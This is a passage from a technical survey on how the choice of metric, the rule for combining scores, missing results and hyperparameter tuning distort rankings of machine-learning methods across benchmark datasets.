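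NODE, a neural network modelled on decision trees, falls from joint fifth place on accuracy to 14th on log loss, presumably because its probabilities are worse than its yes-or-no decisions. McElfresh and colleagues' main finding also depends on the metric. CatBoost leads on accuracy, which they name as their main metric. For the significance tests, they used log loss because accuracy produced many ties, and they reported that TabPFN outperforms all the other learners on average.

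Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, compared a wider range of metrics, using the final entries to the AutoDL contest and its 66 datasets. Pavão ranked the entries by each metric, then mapped the metrics so that those producing similar rankings lie close together. F1 and the Jaccard score almost coincide because, on a yes-or-no task, each can be calculated from the other. Balanced accuracy lies between accuracy and ROC-AUC, and error measures such as the mean squared error lie well away from the rest. The map helps identify metrics that duplicate each other, but it doesn't show how many places an entry would move if the metric changed.

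The choice of metric especially affects which model comes first. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. On 28 of the 48 datasets for which it compared metrics, the model with the best ROC-AUC did not have the best log loss. Part of this disagreement is probably chance, since many of the models have similar scores. The researchers also tuned the models for ROC-AUC on yes-or-no tasks, and tuning for log loss might have changed which models had the best log loss.

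Near ties can make metrics look more different than they are. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), four metrics each ranked five classifiers in a different order on the Emotions dataset. But that experiment used a single test set, and some scores were as close as 0.7339 and 0.7343. A different sample of test rows could easily have reversed such a pair under the same metric.

Two metrics may also rank models similarly under one setting and differently under another, so testing only one setting might make them seem interchangeable. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) examines models that predict how a cell's gene activity responds to an intervention. Two of its metrics, overlap and precision, measure how well a model identifies the genes that change. Tau between their rankings averaged 0.83 with 50 genes in the evaluation, but 0.03 with 4,000. For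 two metrics of numerical accuracy, tau fell only from 0.77 to 0.66.

### Mean score and average rank

The mean score reflects the size of every gap between methods, which suits a user who loses something with each error. Averaging makes sense only if a one-point difference matters equally on every dataset. Painsky gives the example of a regression error that is typically around 0.1 on one dataset and 100 on another, in which case the second dataset almost entirely determines the mean.

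Researchers often deal with this by rescaling the scores on each dataset so that the best learner gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Each learner's rescaled score then depends on which other learners are in the study. Suppose learners A, B and C score 90, 88 and 86 on one dataset and 73, 76 and 66 on another. After rescaling, A has a mean of 0.85 and B has 0.75. Adding a fourth learner that scores 40 on the first dataset and 66 on the second raises B's rescaled score on the first dataset from 0.5 to 0.96. B's mean rises to 0.98 while A's stays at 0.85, so B now ranks above A.

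Average rank doesn't require a common scale and gives every dataset the same weight, but it counts a win by 0.1 points as much as a win by 10. A learner with many narrow wins and a few disastrous losses does well on average rank, even though many users would prefer a learner that usually loses narrowly and occasionally wins by a lot.

In the TabZilla results, the choice between average rank and mean rescaled score matters as much as the choice of metric. TabPFN has the better average rank on log loss and ROC-AUC, but CatBoost has the better mean rescaled score on all four metrics, probably because TabPFN is more often slightly ahead while CatBoost is less often far behind. The biomedical benchmark gives a similar result. The model TabDPT comes first on mean rescaled score and fifth on average rank, and TabICLv2 does the reverse. Neither lead is firm, since Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found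 no significant difference between any two of the ten models with the best average ranks.

### Share of datasets won

Counting first places is a way to predict which learner will win on the next dataset, but it ignores most of the score table. A learner that comes second on every dataset gets zero, the same as one that always comes last. Similar learners also take wins from each other. If A wins on three datasets and B wins on two, A leads. But if we add a near-copy of A that narrowly beats it on two of the datasets A had won, A has only one win and falls behind B.

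Painsky proposes using some of the discarded information. The estimated chance that a learner wins the next dataset is

w₁ × (share of first places) + w₂ × (share of second places) + w₃ × (share of third places)

where the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one place to the next. To choose them, Painsky removes one dataset at a time, predicts its winner from the others, and keeps the weights that predict best. If a few learners dominate, w₁ comes out close to 1. If many are about equally likely to win, second and third places get more weight, because who came first was partly luck.

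On the 36 hardest TabZilla datasets, for example, the boosted-tree programs CatBoost and XGBoost each won eight times, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only five. Painsky's method ranks XGBoost first, with a 28% chance of winning the next dataset against 24% for CatBoost. On datasets held out from the calculation, the method's predictions of the winner had an average log loss of 1.78, compared with 1.86 for counting wins. This means the typical probability given to the actual winner rose from about 16% to 17%. The gains were even smaller on two larger collections.

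The method therefore helps a little, mostly where there are few wins. Its estimates apply only to datasets like those in the collection. McElfresh and colleagues chose these 36 datasets partly by looking at which learners did well on them, so a user's next dataset may be of a different kind.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each learner a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that

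chance that A beats B on a dataset = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An Elo rating expresses the same strength on another scale, as 400 times its base-10 logarithm plus a constant. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. In chess, players' ratings change after every game, so their final ratings depend on the order of the games. Matches in a benchmark have no natural order, and benchmark builders can avoid this dependence by fitting all the strengths at once.

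Elo's fitted strengths make each learner's expected number of wins over its rivals equal to its actual number. If every learner has a score on every dataset, each pair of learners is compared equally often, so a learner with more wins must have a higher strength. Elo then orders the learners exactly as average rank does, so it converts average ranks into odds but can't correct any of their faults.

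The Borda count, which awards points for each place, also gives the same order as average rank on a complete table. But Painsky reports that these ways of ranking produce different top threes on the same studies. On a collection of 111 datasets, for example, Bradley-Terry puts CatBoost first, while average rank and the Borda count both put AutoGluon first but disagree about second place. All three would agree if the results were complete and ties were split evenly, so the differences must come from something else, such as missing results or the treatment of ties.

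The model also gives each learner a single number, so it can't represent a learner that usually beats a strong rival but usually loses to a weak one.

### When the matches are single answers

For language models, researchers often compute these ratings by treating each test question as a match. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared this approach with ordinary overall scores. In one test, nine models judged whether online comments were toxic, and the model whose output was closer to the correct answer won the match. Spearman's correlation between the accuracy ranking and the Bradley-Terry ranking was −0.23. In another test, where eight methods sorted reviews by sentiment, it was 0.90.

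The negative correlation came from overconfident models. One of the nine gave only probabilities of 0 and 1, so it won a match almost every time it was right. Bold would beat Cautious in the same way, because it is closer to the correct answer on nine of the ten questions, even though its log loss is worse. When Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every model's output to yes or no, the correlation for toxic comments rose to 0.93, although 88% of the matches then ended in ties.

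These correlations are rough because they rest on eight or nine models. For the toxic comments, the researchers also had no official answers, so they used the majority vote of the nine models. "Accuracy" there means agreement with that vote.

Levtsov and Ustalov also tested rare but large errors by adding long random strings to 5% of the texts that some models had written. The altered models dropped towards the bottom on two standard measures of distance from a reference text, but the Bradley-Terry ranking hardly changed, because one terrible answer loses only one match. They conclude that overall scores give more reliable rankings, while pairwise comparison can pick out good models whose overall scores are low because of a few bad failures. In a medical application, the user may want such failures to lower a model's rank.

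### How a third learner changes the verdict

When learners are compared by average rank, the order of two learners can depend on others that the reader doesn't care about. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D on three datasets and B, C, D, A on two. B then has a better average rank than A, 1.6 against 2.2. If C and D are removed, A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6.

| Learner | Place on three datasets | Place on two datasets | Average rank | Average rank without C and D |
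|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | – |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | – |

With all four learners, B has a better average rank than A (1.6 against 2.2). Without C and D, A ranks better (1.4 against 1.6), although no score of A or B has changed. Bradley-Terry ratings reverse in the same way. When fitted to all four learners, they put B about 135 Elo points ahead of A, which implies that B beats A on 69% of datasets, although it did so on 40%.

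The first verdict is defensible. Ranks ignore the size of the gap between two scores, but the positions of C and D give some indication of it. A finishes three places behind B when it loses and only one place ahead when it wins. If C and D were a fair sample of possible learners, this would be useful evidence that A's losses are by a wide margin.

The defence fails if C and D are variants of B. In the example they always finish right behind B, as weakened versions of it would. Adding just one such variant reverses the order, because it raises A's average rank from 1.4 to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6. This can easily happen in an honest paper. Researchers who propose a new learner often include simplified versions to show that each component helps, and each one widens the new learner's apparent lead over a competing method.

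Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. They made weakened versions of two strong methods, TS-CHIEF and DrCIF, by averaging their accuracies with those of a poorer method. When the study included the weakened TS-CHIEF, the original TS-CHIEF ranked above DrCIF and the difference was not significant. When they replaced it with the weakened DrCIF, the original DrCIF ranked higher and the difference became significant. The p-value for the pair was the same both times, so the significance changed only because Holm's threshold did. Swapping real methods also changed the order. Replacing ResNet with STSF moved DrCIF above a third method, InceptionTime.

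### Tests that inherit the fault

Any test based on average ranks, such as the Nemenyi test, has the same weakness. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Two of the classifiers were naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. When these two were compared alongside one pair of other classifiers, the test statistic for their difference was 3.06, above the significance threshold of 2.64. Alongside a different pair, it was 2.46, so the difference was no longer significant.

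The researchers then tried every possible choice of companions. The difference was significant in 7 of the 10 studies with two companions, 9 of the 10 with three, and 3 of the 5 with four. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time.

Two invented examples show that adding learners to a comparison can create a false difference or hide a real one. In the first, two learners are equal over 20 datasets, each winning ten by 30 points. Adding three others moves the original two 1.5 places apart in average rank, above the critical difference of 1.4, so the test wrongly finds a difference between them. In the second, one learner is truly better than its rival, and a sign test on the two alone would detect this 94% of the time. Adding three much stronger learners leaves the gap in average rank between the original two unchanged, but the gap needed for significance more than doubles, and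 the test on all five detects the difference less than 5% of the time.

### Comparing two learners at a time

The pairwise tests that Benavoli and colleagues recommend fix the significance claims but not the order by average rank. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues replace the diagram of average ranks with a pairwise comparison matrix. It has a row and a column for each method, and each cell contains the mean difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. The methods appear in order of mean score. Adding a method adds a row and a column but doesn't change the existing cells or the order of the existing methods.

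Four cells from their example on 108 datasets show how much an average rank leaves out:

| Comparison | Mean lead in accuracy | Wins, ties, losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET over ROCKET | 1.19 points | 63, 10, 35 | 0.002 |
| ROCKET over H-InceptionTime | 0.08 points | 51, 8, 49 | 0.75 |
| ROCKET over InceptionTime | 0.41 points | 58, 7, 43 | 0.15 |
| H-InceptionTime over InceptionTime | 0.33 points | 51, 21, 36 | 0.049 |

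ROCKET has a larger mean lead over InceptionTime than H-InceptionTime does, but only H-InceptionTime's lead is significant at the 5% level. H-InceptionTime is a variant of InceptionTime, so the gap between them varies less from dataset to dataset. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues advise using the p-values only to describe how strongly two methods differ on these datasets. Researchers usually develop their methods on the same benchmark, so its datasets are no longer a fresh sample.

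Comparing learners in pairs may not produce a consistent order. Suppose three learners rank A, B, C on one dataset, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two of the three datasets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Win counts can form this kind of cycle, but mean differences can't, because A's mean lead over C always equals its lead over B plus B's lead over C. A matrix sorted by mean score may therefore place a learner above another that beats it on most datasets.

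In *Bake off redux*, Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) warn that the usual diagram, which joins learners with a bar if they don't differ significantly, "can be deceptive". Learner A may be significantly better than B, and B significantly better than C, without A being significantly better than C. The diagram then shows no bar, so readers assume that all three differ. The paper therefore adds a grid of pairwise results with unadjusted p-values to its comparison of time-series classifiers on 112 datasets.

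No combining rule escapes all of these problems. As Pavão explains, ranking learners by datasets is mathematically the same as ranking candidates by votes. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more candidates, a rule that uses only the order on each dataset cannot always do all of the following:

- produce a complete ranking
- put A above B when every dataset does
- ignore other learners when ordering A and B
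- avoid simply copying one dataset.

The mean score gets around the theorem by using the size of the scores, but then the scales have to be comparable.

Pavão nevertheless favours average rank as a practical choice, because in experiments on machine-learning benchmarks it gave stable rankings that carried over well to new tasks. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view of Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, who are concerned with changes in the learners, while Pavão is mainly concerned with changes in the datasets. Average rank carries little risk for a benchmark with a fixed list of learners, but researchers who choose the competitors for a paper need results that don't depend on that choice.

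### Choosing after seeing the results

Researchers who choose the metric and the rule for combining scores after seeing the scores make comparisons that readers can't count. Suppose two learners are equally good, and a researcher tests the difference on four metrics at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant 19% of the time. Metrics usually agree to some extent, however. If the test results had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the chance would be about 11%, still more than double the stated 5%. A researcher looking for any lead by a preferred learner, significant or not, would find one on at least one of the four metrics about 69% of the time.

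Each metric can be paired with each rule for combining scores, so four metrics and four rules give 16 possible rankings, and adding or dropping a method can produce more. In the TabZilla results, four metrics and two rules give eight comparisons between CatBoost and TabPFN. CatBoost leads in six and TabPFN in two, so a supporter of either could truthfully report a win. Holm's correction doesn't prevent this selective reporting, because it adjusts only for the tests that appear in the paper.

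The choice of metric or combining rule can change the order even when researchers have no bad intentions. McElfresh and colleagues gave a sensible reason for testing log loss instead of accuracy, and the switch still changed which method ranked first. They published the rankings for all four metrics, so readers can see that the top two methods trade places. When a paper reports only one metric and one rule, readers can't tell whether the others gave the same order or whether the researcher tried them and left them out. Researchers can remove this doubt by naming the metric and the rule before the first run, provided they base the choice on what users will do with the predictions.

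## What happens when many methods were never run on the same datasets?

In most of the comparisons described so far, a single team ran every learner on every dataset. Many fields have no such study, so anyone who wants to compare dozens of methods has to collect scores from separate papers into one table, where most cells stay empty. The gaps can also bias the ranking, because authors decide which scores to publish.

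### How the cells come to be empty

Suppose that 50 papers each introduce a new method and test it, along with the same four baselines, on 10 datasets picked at random from 100. The combined table covers 100 datasets and 54 methods, so it has 5,400 cells. The new methods fill 500 cells and the baselines at most 400, so at least 83% of the table is empty. On average, two new methods share only one dataset, which is little evidence about which of them is better.

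Gaps in real data are less random. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) attributes many missing scores in language research to the cost of running large models on large benchmarks. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 language models on 316 benchmarks, but found scores for only 4,493 of the 59,408 model-benchmark pairs, or 7.6%. Well-known models on well-known benchmarks make up a disproportionate share of the available scores, and developers often test new models on different benchmarks from the ones they used for older models.

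Authors can also choose datasets that favour their method. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a worthless idea, selecting twenty datasets from the archive on which it beat the baseline. Papers often report results on part of this archive without explaining the selection, so readers can't tell whether the authors chose the datasets before or after seeing the scores.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's rank. They ran 13 forecasting methods on common datasets, then searched for the subsets that made each method look best. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. With three datasets, 7 of the 13 methods could come first and 12 could reach the top three. With four, 6 could come first and 10 could reach the top three. With six, 10 could still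 reach the top three.

These searches show what authors could do, but they don't measure how often authors do it. The same pattern can arise honestly, for example when researchers design a method for long series and then test it on long series.

### A table of 87 methods

Tax, Bockting and Hiemstra (2015), in *A Cross-Benchmark Comparison of 87 Learning to Rank Methods*, tried to build a ranking from such a table. "Learning to rank" means learning to put search results in a useful order. The researchers searched the literature for results on 20 standard datasets and found 87 methods with usable scores. They discarded about 30 studies that gave no exact numbers, often only graphs, and others whose baselines scored higher than in the official runs. Three of their four metrics are versions of NDCG, which rewards putting the most relevant documents near the top, computed on the first 3, 5 or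 10 results. The fourth, MAP, counts each document as either relevant or not. For NDCG on the first 10 results, about one cell in six has a score.

Average rank doesn't work on such a table, because coming third means something different among four methods than among forty. Tax and colleagues instead counted how many opponents each method beat:

Normalized Winning Number = comparisons won / Ideal Winning Number

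A method's Ideal Winning Number is the number of comparisons it would win if it beat every opponent on every dataset where both have scores. Suppose a method has scores on two datasets, with eight opponents on one and four on the other. Its Ideal Winning Number is 12. If it beats six opponents on the first dataset and three on the second, its Normalized Winning Number is 9/12, or 0.75.

The following methods did well on one or both numbers, with all four metrics combined:

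| Method | Most datasets on any one metric | Ideal Winning Number | Normalized Winning Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaNeuralRank | 1 | 15 | 1.00 |
| LARF | 3 | 379 | 0.99 |
| LRUF | 4 | 460 | 0.98 |
| FSMRank | 7 | 482 | 0.76 |
| FenchelRank | 5 | 505 | 0.73 |
| SmoothRank | 7 | 653 | 0.60 |
| ListNet | 12 | 931 | 0.50 |

LambdaNeuralRank has a perfect record because it beat five opponents on one dataset. CoList also has perfect scores on two metrics, but it had only one opponent on each. On NDCG for the first 10 results, it beat only one of six opponents. RankDE beat all 16 opponents on one dataset by MAP, but only 2 of 11 by NDCG for the first 10 results.

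### Perfect records by chance

Luck alone can produce records like these. If 20 equally good methods are compared on a dataset, each has a 5% chance of beating the other 19. Among 40 methods tested only once in this way, about two will have a perfect record. If all 40 had been tested on two datasets, each would have a 0.25% chance of a perfect record, and we would expect to see one in only about one table in ten. A perfect record is more likely to be luck when there are fewer opponents. A method has a one in six chance of beating five equally good opponents, the number LambdaNeuralRank beat, and a one in two chance of beating one.

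If 20 equally good methods are each scored by the share of the other 19 they beat, a method's score has a standard deviation of about 0.30 on a single dataset and about 0.09 when averaged over 12. Methods tested on only a few datasets will therefore fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking, while those tested on many stay near the middle.

But luck can't explain why scores fall as coverage rises. The methods from LARF down in the table above had to show this pattern, because Tax and colleagues selected methods that no other method beat on both score and coverage. However, the pattern also appears in the full results, where the 12 methods with more than 600 comparisons have a mean Normalized Winning Number of 0.36, against 0.58 for the other 75. If luck were the only cause, both groups would average about 0.5.

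All 12 are official baselines, whose scores come with LETOR, a widely used collection of datasets. Researchers who publish a new method usually want to show that it beats these baselines, so the baselines lose many comparisons. The newer methods may be better, or researchers may have published results only for the datasets on which their methods won, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

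The Ideal Winning Number is also an unreliable measure of how well tested a method is. LARF's 379 comparisons come from only three datasets, with many opponents and four metrics. LAC-MR-OR has 235 comparisons, but it has MAP scores on 12 datasets. If LARF happens to suit one of its three datasets, it will beat most opponents there on every metric, so those results are far from independent, and the evidence that LAC-MR-OR will do well on new datasets is stronger.

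Tax and colleagues checked how much their results depended on any one metric or dataset. Leaving out MAP raised FSMRank's share of wins by almost 0.1, while the shares of the other leading methods never moved by more than about 0.03. When they left out one dataset at a time, the number of comparisons for LARF and LRUF varied unusually little, but the researchers warn that this doesn't make the two methods' performance certain. All of LARF's results come from one paper and all of LRUF's from another by the same author. If that author's procedure was too favourable, the remaining results would have the same bias whichever dataset was left out. A method with only one dataset can't be checked this way.

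### Tables assembled today

The problem persists in newer research on unbalanced data, where the central method, SMOTE, creates artificial examples of the rare category. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a November 2026 survey of this research, examined 73 papers with experiments. They used 775 datasets, 552 of which appear in only one paper. The most popular, ecoli, appears in 29 papers.

If we count all versions made from the same source, ecoli data appear in 42 of the 73 papers, and 41 of the 491 source families account for half of all uses. Two versions of the yeast dataset contain the same 51 examples of the rare category and differ only in the other examples, so together they provide less evidence than two separate datasets would.

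Even datasets with the same name can differ between papers. Of the 192 datasets whose size is stated in at least two papers, 90 have conflicting sizes. For example, "thyroid" has 7,200 rows in five papers and 720 in four. Someone who puts these scores in one row of a table would be comparing methods on different problems. The 24 most recent studies also use 19 different combinations of metrics. The survey concludes that nobody can pool the published results into a ranking.

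The survey could still compare new methods with plain SMOTE within each paper. Excluding ties, the new method won 79% of 1,395 comparisons, each on one dataset and one metric. In a slightly wider group of 43 papers, 19% of the datasets the papers listed were missing from the table comparing the new method with SMOTE. The survey also looked for signs that authors had helped their methods by modifying the datasets, and found none. New methods won 75% of the comparisons on modified or artificial data and 80% on original data.

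### Linking methods through shared opponents

A rating model such as Elo can compare two methods that were never run on the same dataset, as long as a chain of comparisons with other methods links them. If A beats B and B beats C, the model predicts that A would probably beat C.

Suppose some researchers compare A with B on 100 datasets, and others compare C with D on 100 different ones. A beats B on 64, which puts A 100 Elo points ahead. We can't tell from these results how A compares with C, because we could add 500 points to the ratings of both C and D and the model would fit the results just as well.

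Now suppose somebody runs B and C on four shared datasets and each wins two. The model rates B and C as equal and puts A 100 points above C. The standard error of a fitted gap between two methods that met on n datasets is about

174 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) Elo points

where p is the share of datasets that one of them won. For the four datasets that link B and C, this is 174 points. For A and B it is 36, so the standard error of the gap between A and C is √(174² + 36²), or 178. The estimated lead of 100 points is therefore almost worthless. Even thousands more datasets within each group couldn't bring the standard error below 174, because everything depends on the four that link them.

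*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. Models that leave the site are no longer compared with others, so the remaining models can lose the comparisons that link them. In simulations, the ratings gave the true order when comparisons densely linked all the models, but misplaced four models when links were missing.

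Ratings can be infinite even when shared datasets link all the methods. A method that has won all its matches, as LambdaNeuralRank would have, gets an infinite rating because raising its rating always improves the model's fit. Many programs avoid this by pulling all ratings towards a common value. They then also rank unlinked groups against each other, although the results contain no information about that order.

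Comparing methods A and C through a third method, B, also assumes that B is about equally strong on the datasets it shares with each. If B suits the datasets it shares with A but not those it shares with C, the model will underrate A relative to C.

Some models use the scores themselves instead of wins. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 language models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores, which is 19% of the possible cells. They assume that

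expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A score of 50% means that the two are equal. A model with a good score on a hard benchmark can therefore rank above one with an excellent score on an easy benchmark, even if they have no benchmark in common. To have enough overlap, the researchers dropped models with three or fewer benchmarks.

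As with Elo ratings, a single number doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Claude models did better than this formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. If a developer mostly publishes results on the kinds of benchmark its model is good at, the model's estimated capability will be too high.

### When the gaps depend on the results

Gaps do little harm to a rating model if they have nothing to do with the results, apart from making it less precise. They do more harm if authors are more likely to publish wins than losses. In that case,

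observed odds of a win = true odds × (share of wins published / share of losses published)

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline, but its developers publish every win and only half of the losses. Published wins then outnumber published losses 2 to 1, so the method appears to win 67% of the time, which is a lead of 120 Elo points. Adding more papers with the same selective reporting makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

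The formula also applies to the 79% win rate against SMOTE. If the new methods were no better than SMOTE, their authors would have had to leave out 73% of the losses to reach that rate, and about 37% of all rows would be missing. The survey found only 19% missing, so missing rows alone probably can't explain the win rate. But the 19% covers only datasets that the authors listed. It excludes datasets they never mentioned and methods they never published.

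Economists often correct for selective data with a method developed by James Heckman. It fits two equations at once, one for the score and one for whether anyone reports it. If reporting is more likely when a score is higher than expected, the unexplained parts of the two equations are positively correlated, and the model adjusts for this. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried the correction on results from Papers with Code, a site that collected scores from published papers. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The other estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for two versions of an image dataset and −0.90 for machine translation.

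To work reliably, the correction needs a variable that affects whether authors report a score but not the score itself. The paper suggests page limits and dataset release dates. For example, authors can't report a score on a dataset released after their paper, however well their method would have done on it. Until someone collects this information, the size of the bias in a pooled ranking remains unknown.

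### Filling in missing scores

Suppose a typical method scores 92 on an easy dataset and 50 on a hard one. Method P was run only on the hard dataset, where it scored 60, and method Q only on the easy one, where it scored 90. Averaging the available scores puts Q 30 points ahead, even though P was 10 points above the typical score for its dataset and Q was 2 points below.

Filling each gap with the typical score puts P ahead, with an average of 76 to Q's 70, but it assumes that P would get the typical score on the easy dataset. The more gaps a method has, the closer its average moves to that of a typical method.

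In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) show how much the handling of missing scores can affect a ranking. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 versions of language models on 148 benchmarks, covering 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They ranked the models in several ways and tested how well each ranking matched results on held-out benchmarks. A simple one-number summary of each model reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.65 when they filled the gaps with averages. A similar summary that used only the published scores reached 0.78, and a slightly more flexible one reached 0.82.

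Better predictions of the missing scores are possible. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed models and benchmarks with few scores, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the cells filled. Their program, BenchPress, starts from the model's usual strength and the benchmark's usual difficulty, then adds a correction based on two hidden factors that describe what kind of work each model is good at. It uses log-odds instead of percentages so that its prediction for P on the easy dataset can't exceed 100%. When the researchers hid known scores, BenchPress typically predicted them to within 4.6 points.

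The predictions are accurate enough to separate models that are far apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used predictions for the hidden scores to order pairs of models on the same benchmark. The order was right 84% of the time, and 92% when the true gap was at least five points. These figures are medians over benchmarks, but together with the numbers of pairs they suggest that pairs less than five points apart were ordered correctly only about 56% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

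Predictions may also be less accurate for scores that are really missing. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes that researchers can test such predictions only on published scores. If developers withhold disappointing scores, a program that learns from the published ones will predict values that are too high, and testing it on published scores that were hidden from it won't reveal this. Filled-in scores are also not new evidence, so counting a filled-in row as another dataset in a significance test makes the result look more certain than it is.

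### Using only the complete part

Another option is to keep only methods that were all run on the same datasets. This avoids guessing any scores, but it can leave very little data. In the table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 42 models have scores on the same four benchmarks, but only 11 share seven benchmarks and six share 13. The models and benchmarks that remain are also mostly popular ones. For ordinary tables, this approach would leave out every dataset too large for the most limited learner, so the ranking would apply only to small datasets.

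Comparing two methods on all the datasets they share keeps more of the data. But each pair is then compared on its own set of datasets, so the results for different pairs may not fit into a single ranking.

To test how much information is lost by selecting benchmarks, Lin and Lin ranked the same models using ten well-known benchmarks, then using all the usable ones. With the full set, the correlation with held-out benchmarks rose from about 0.77 to 0.80. This is a real gain, but much smaller than the gain from not filling the gaps with averages.

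Keeping everything also gives extra weight to benchmarks that appear several times under different names. When Lin and Lin added four copies of each of eight benchmarks, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking if every column counted equally. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places. But if each of five near-copies has a fifth of the normal weight and a developer reports only one of them, the ability they measure counts too little for that developer's model. Lin and Lin therefore calculate the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks its developer reported.

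### Choosing the next run

The most direct remedy is to run some of the missing experiments, and a few well-chosen ones can reduce the uncertainty more than many others. In the example with four methods, the lead of A over C had a standard error of 178 points. Comparing A with B on 20 more datasets would reduce it only to 177, while comparing B with C on 20 more, with each winning half, would reduce it to about 80. Comparing B with C may take only 20 runs, because C already has scores on 100 datasets and the researcher can run B on 20 of them, using the same splits and metric.

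When a researcher uses earlier results to choose each run, the gaps also depend on the results. But those earlier results are all in the table, so a rating model can take them into account, unlike scores that authors saw and withheld.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, set up this problem as a loop. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, which here are programs that perform tasks such as playing video games. It receives a score for each and updates its ranking. The researchers compared the algorithms by their average ranking error over 10,000 rounds. They used artificial data with eight agents and 50 tasks, and real results of eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table gives the average share of pairs in the wrong order:

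| How the algorithm ranks the agents | Artificial data, similar tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo, fitted to all results so far | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Average score did best on the artificial data but worst on Atari, partly because of how the researchers defined the right answer. Nobody knows the true order of the Atari agents, so they used the order that disagrees least with the orders on the 57 games. Soft Condorcet aims for almost exactly that, because it looks for ratings that contradict as few of the individual results as possible, while an average also depends on the size of each gap. Some of the 26% therefore comes from a different definition of "better", and more rounds wouldn't remove it.

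The study offers less evidence about choosing runs than its title suggests. Only 3 of its 17 algorithms adapt the choice of task, and the rest pick tasks at random. One of the three selects a small group of tasks that represents the range of rankings, and it had the lowest error when the agents' rankings differed greatly between tasks. The other two tend to pick tasks on which the agents score badly. Both did poorly on Atari, probably because the agents' ranking on the hardest tasks can be atypical. Lanctot and colleagues leave most other strategies to future work, including the obvious one of choosing the next run where the current ranking is most uncertain.

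## How does tuning make the winner look better than it is?

To tune a learner, a researcher tries several configurations, scores each one and keeps the best. The best score is partly luck, so reporting it as the learner's accuracy makes the learner look better than it is. This can also change a ranking if one learner benefits more than another. Correcting p-values for many comparisons doesn't help, because the correction assumes the scores are unbiased.

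### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose K configurations of a learner are equally good. Each one's score is the true accuracy plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the K is too high on average because it has the most favorable error, an effect called the winner's curse.

To find its size, measure the errors in units of s. One error is below x with probability Φ(x), so K independent errors are all below x with probability Φ(x) multiplied by itself K times. For ten configurations this probability is one half when x is 1.50, so half the time the best score is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at 1.54. In general,

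expected excess = s × m(K)

where m(K) is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. On a test set of 1,000 rows, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points.

| Configurations tried | Expected excess in standard errors | In accuracy points, independent errors | In accuracy points, errors with a correlation of 0.8 |
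|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Trying the first ten configurations causes most of the excess in the winner's score, and trying the next 90 adds less than a point. Using four times as many test rows halves the excess.

The last column is closer to practice, because researchers normally score all configurations on the same test rows. If those rows happen to be easy, every score rises together, and this shared luck can't help one configuration beat another. Only the part of the error that differs between configurations matters. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, that part has a standard deviation of s × √(1 − ρ), so

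expected excess = s × √(1 − ρ) × m(K)

The winner's curse is smaller when classifiers make the same mistakes more often. For example, if two classifiers are each 90% accurate on the 1,000 rows, and exactly one of them is right on 36 of those rows, their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

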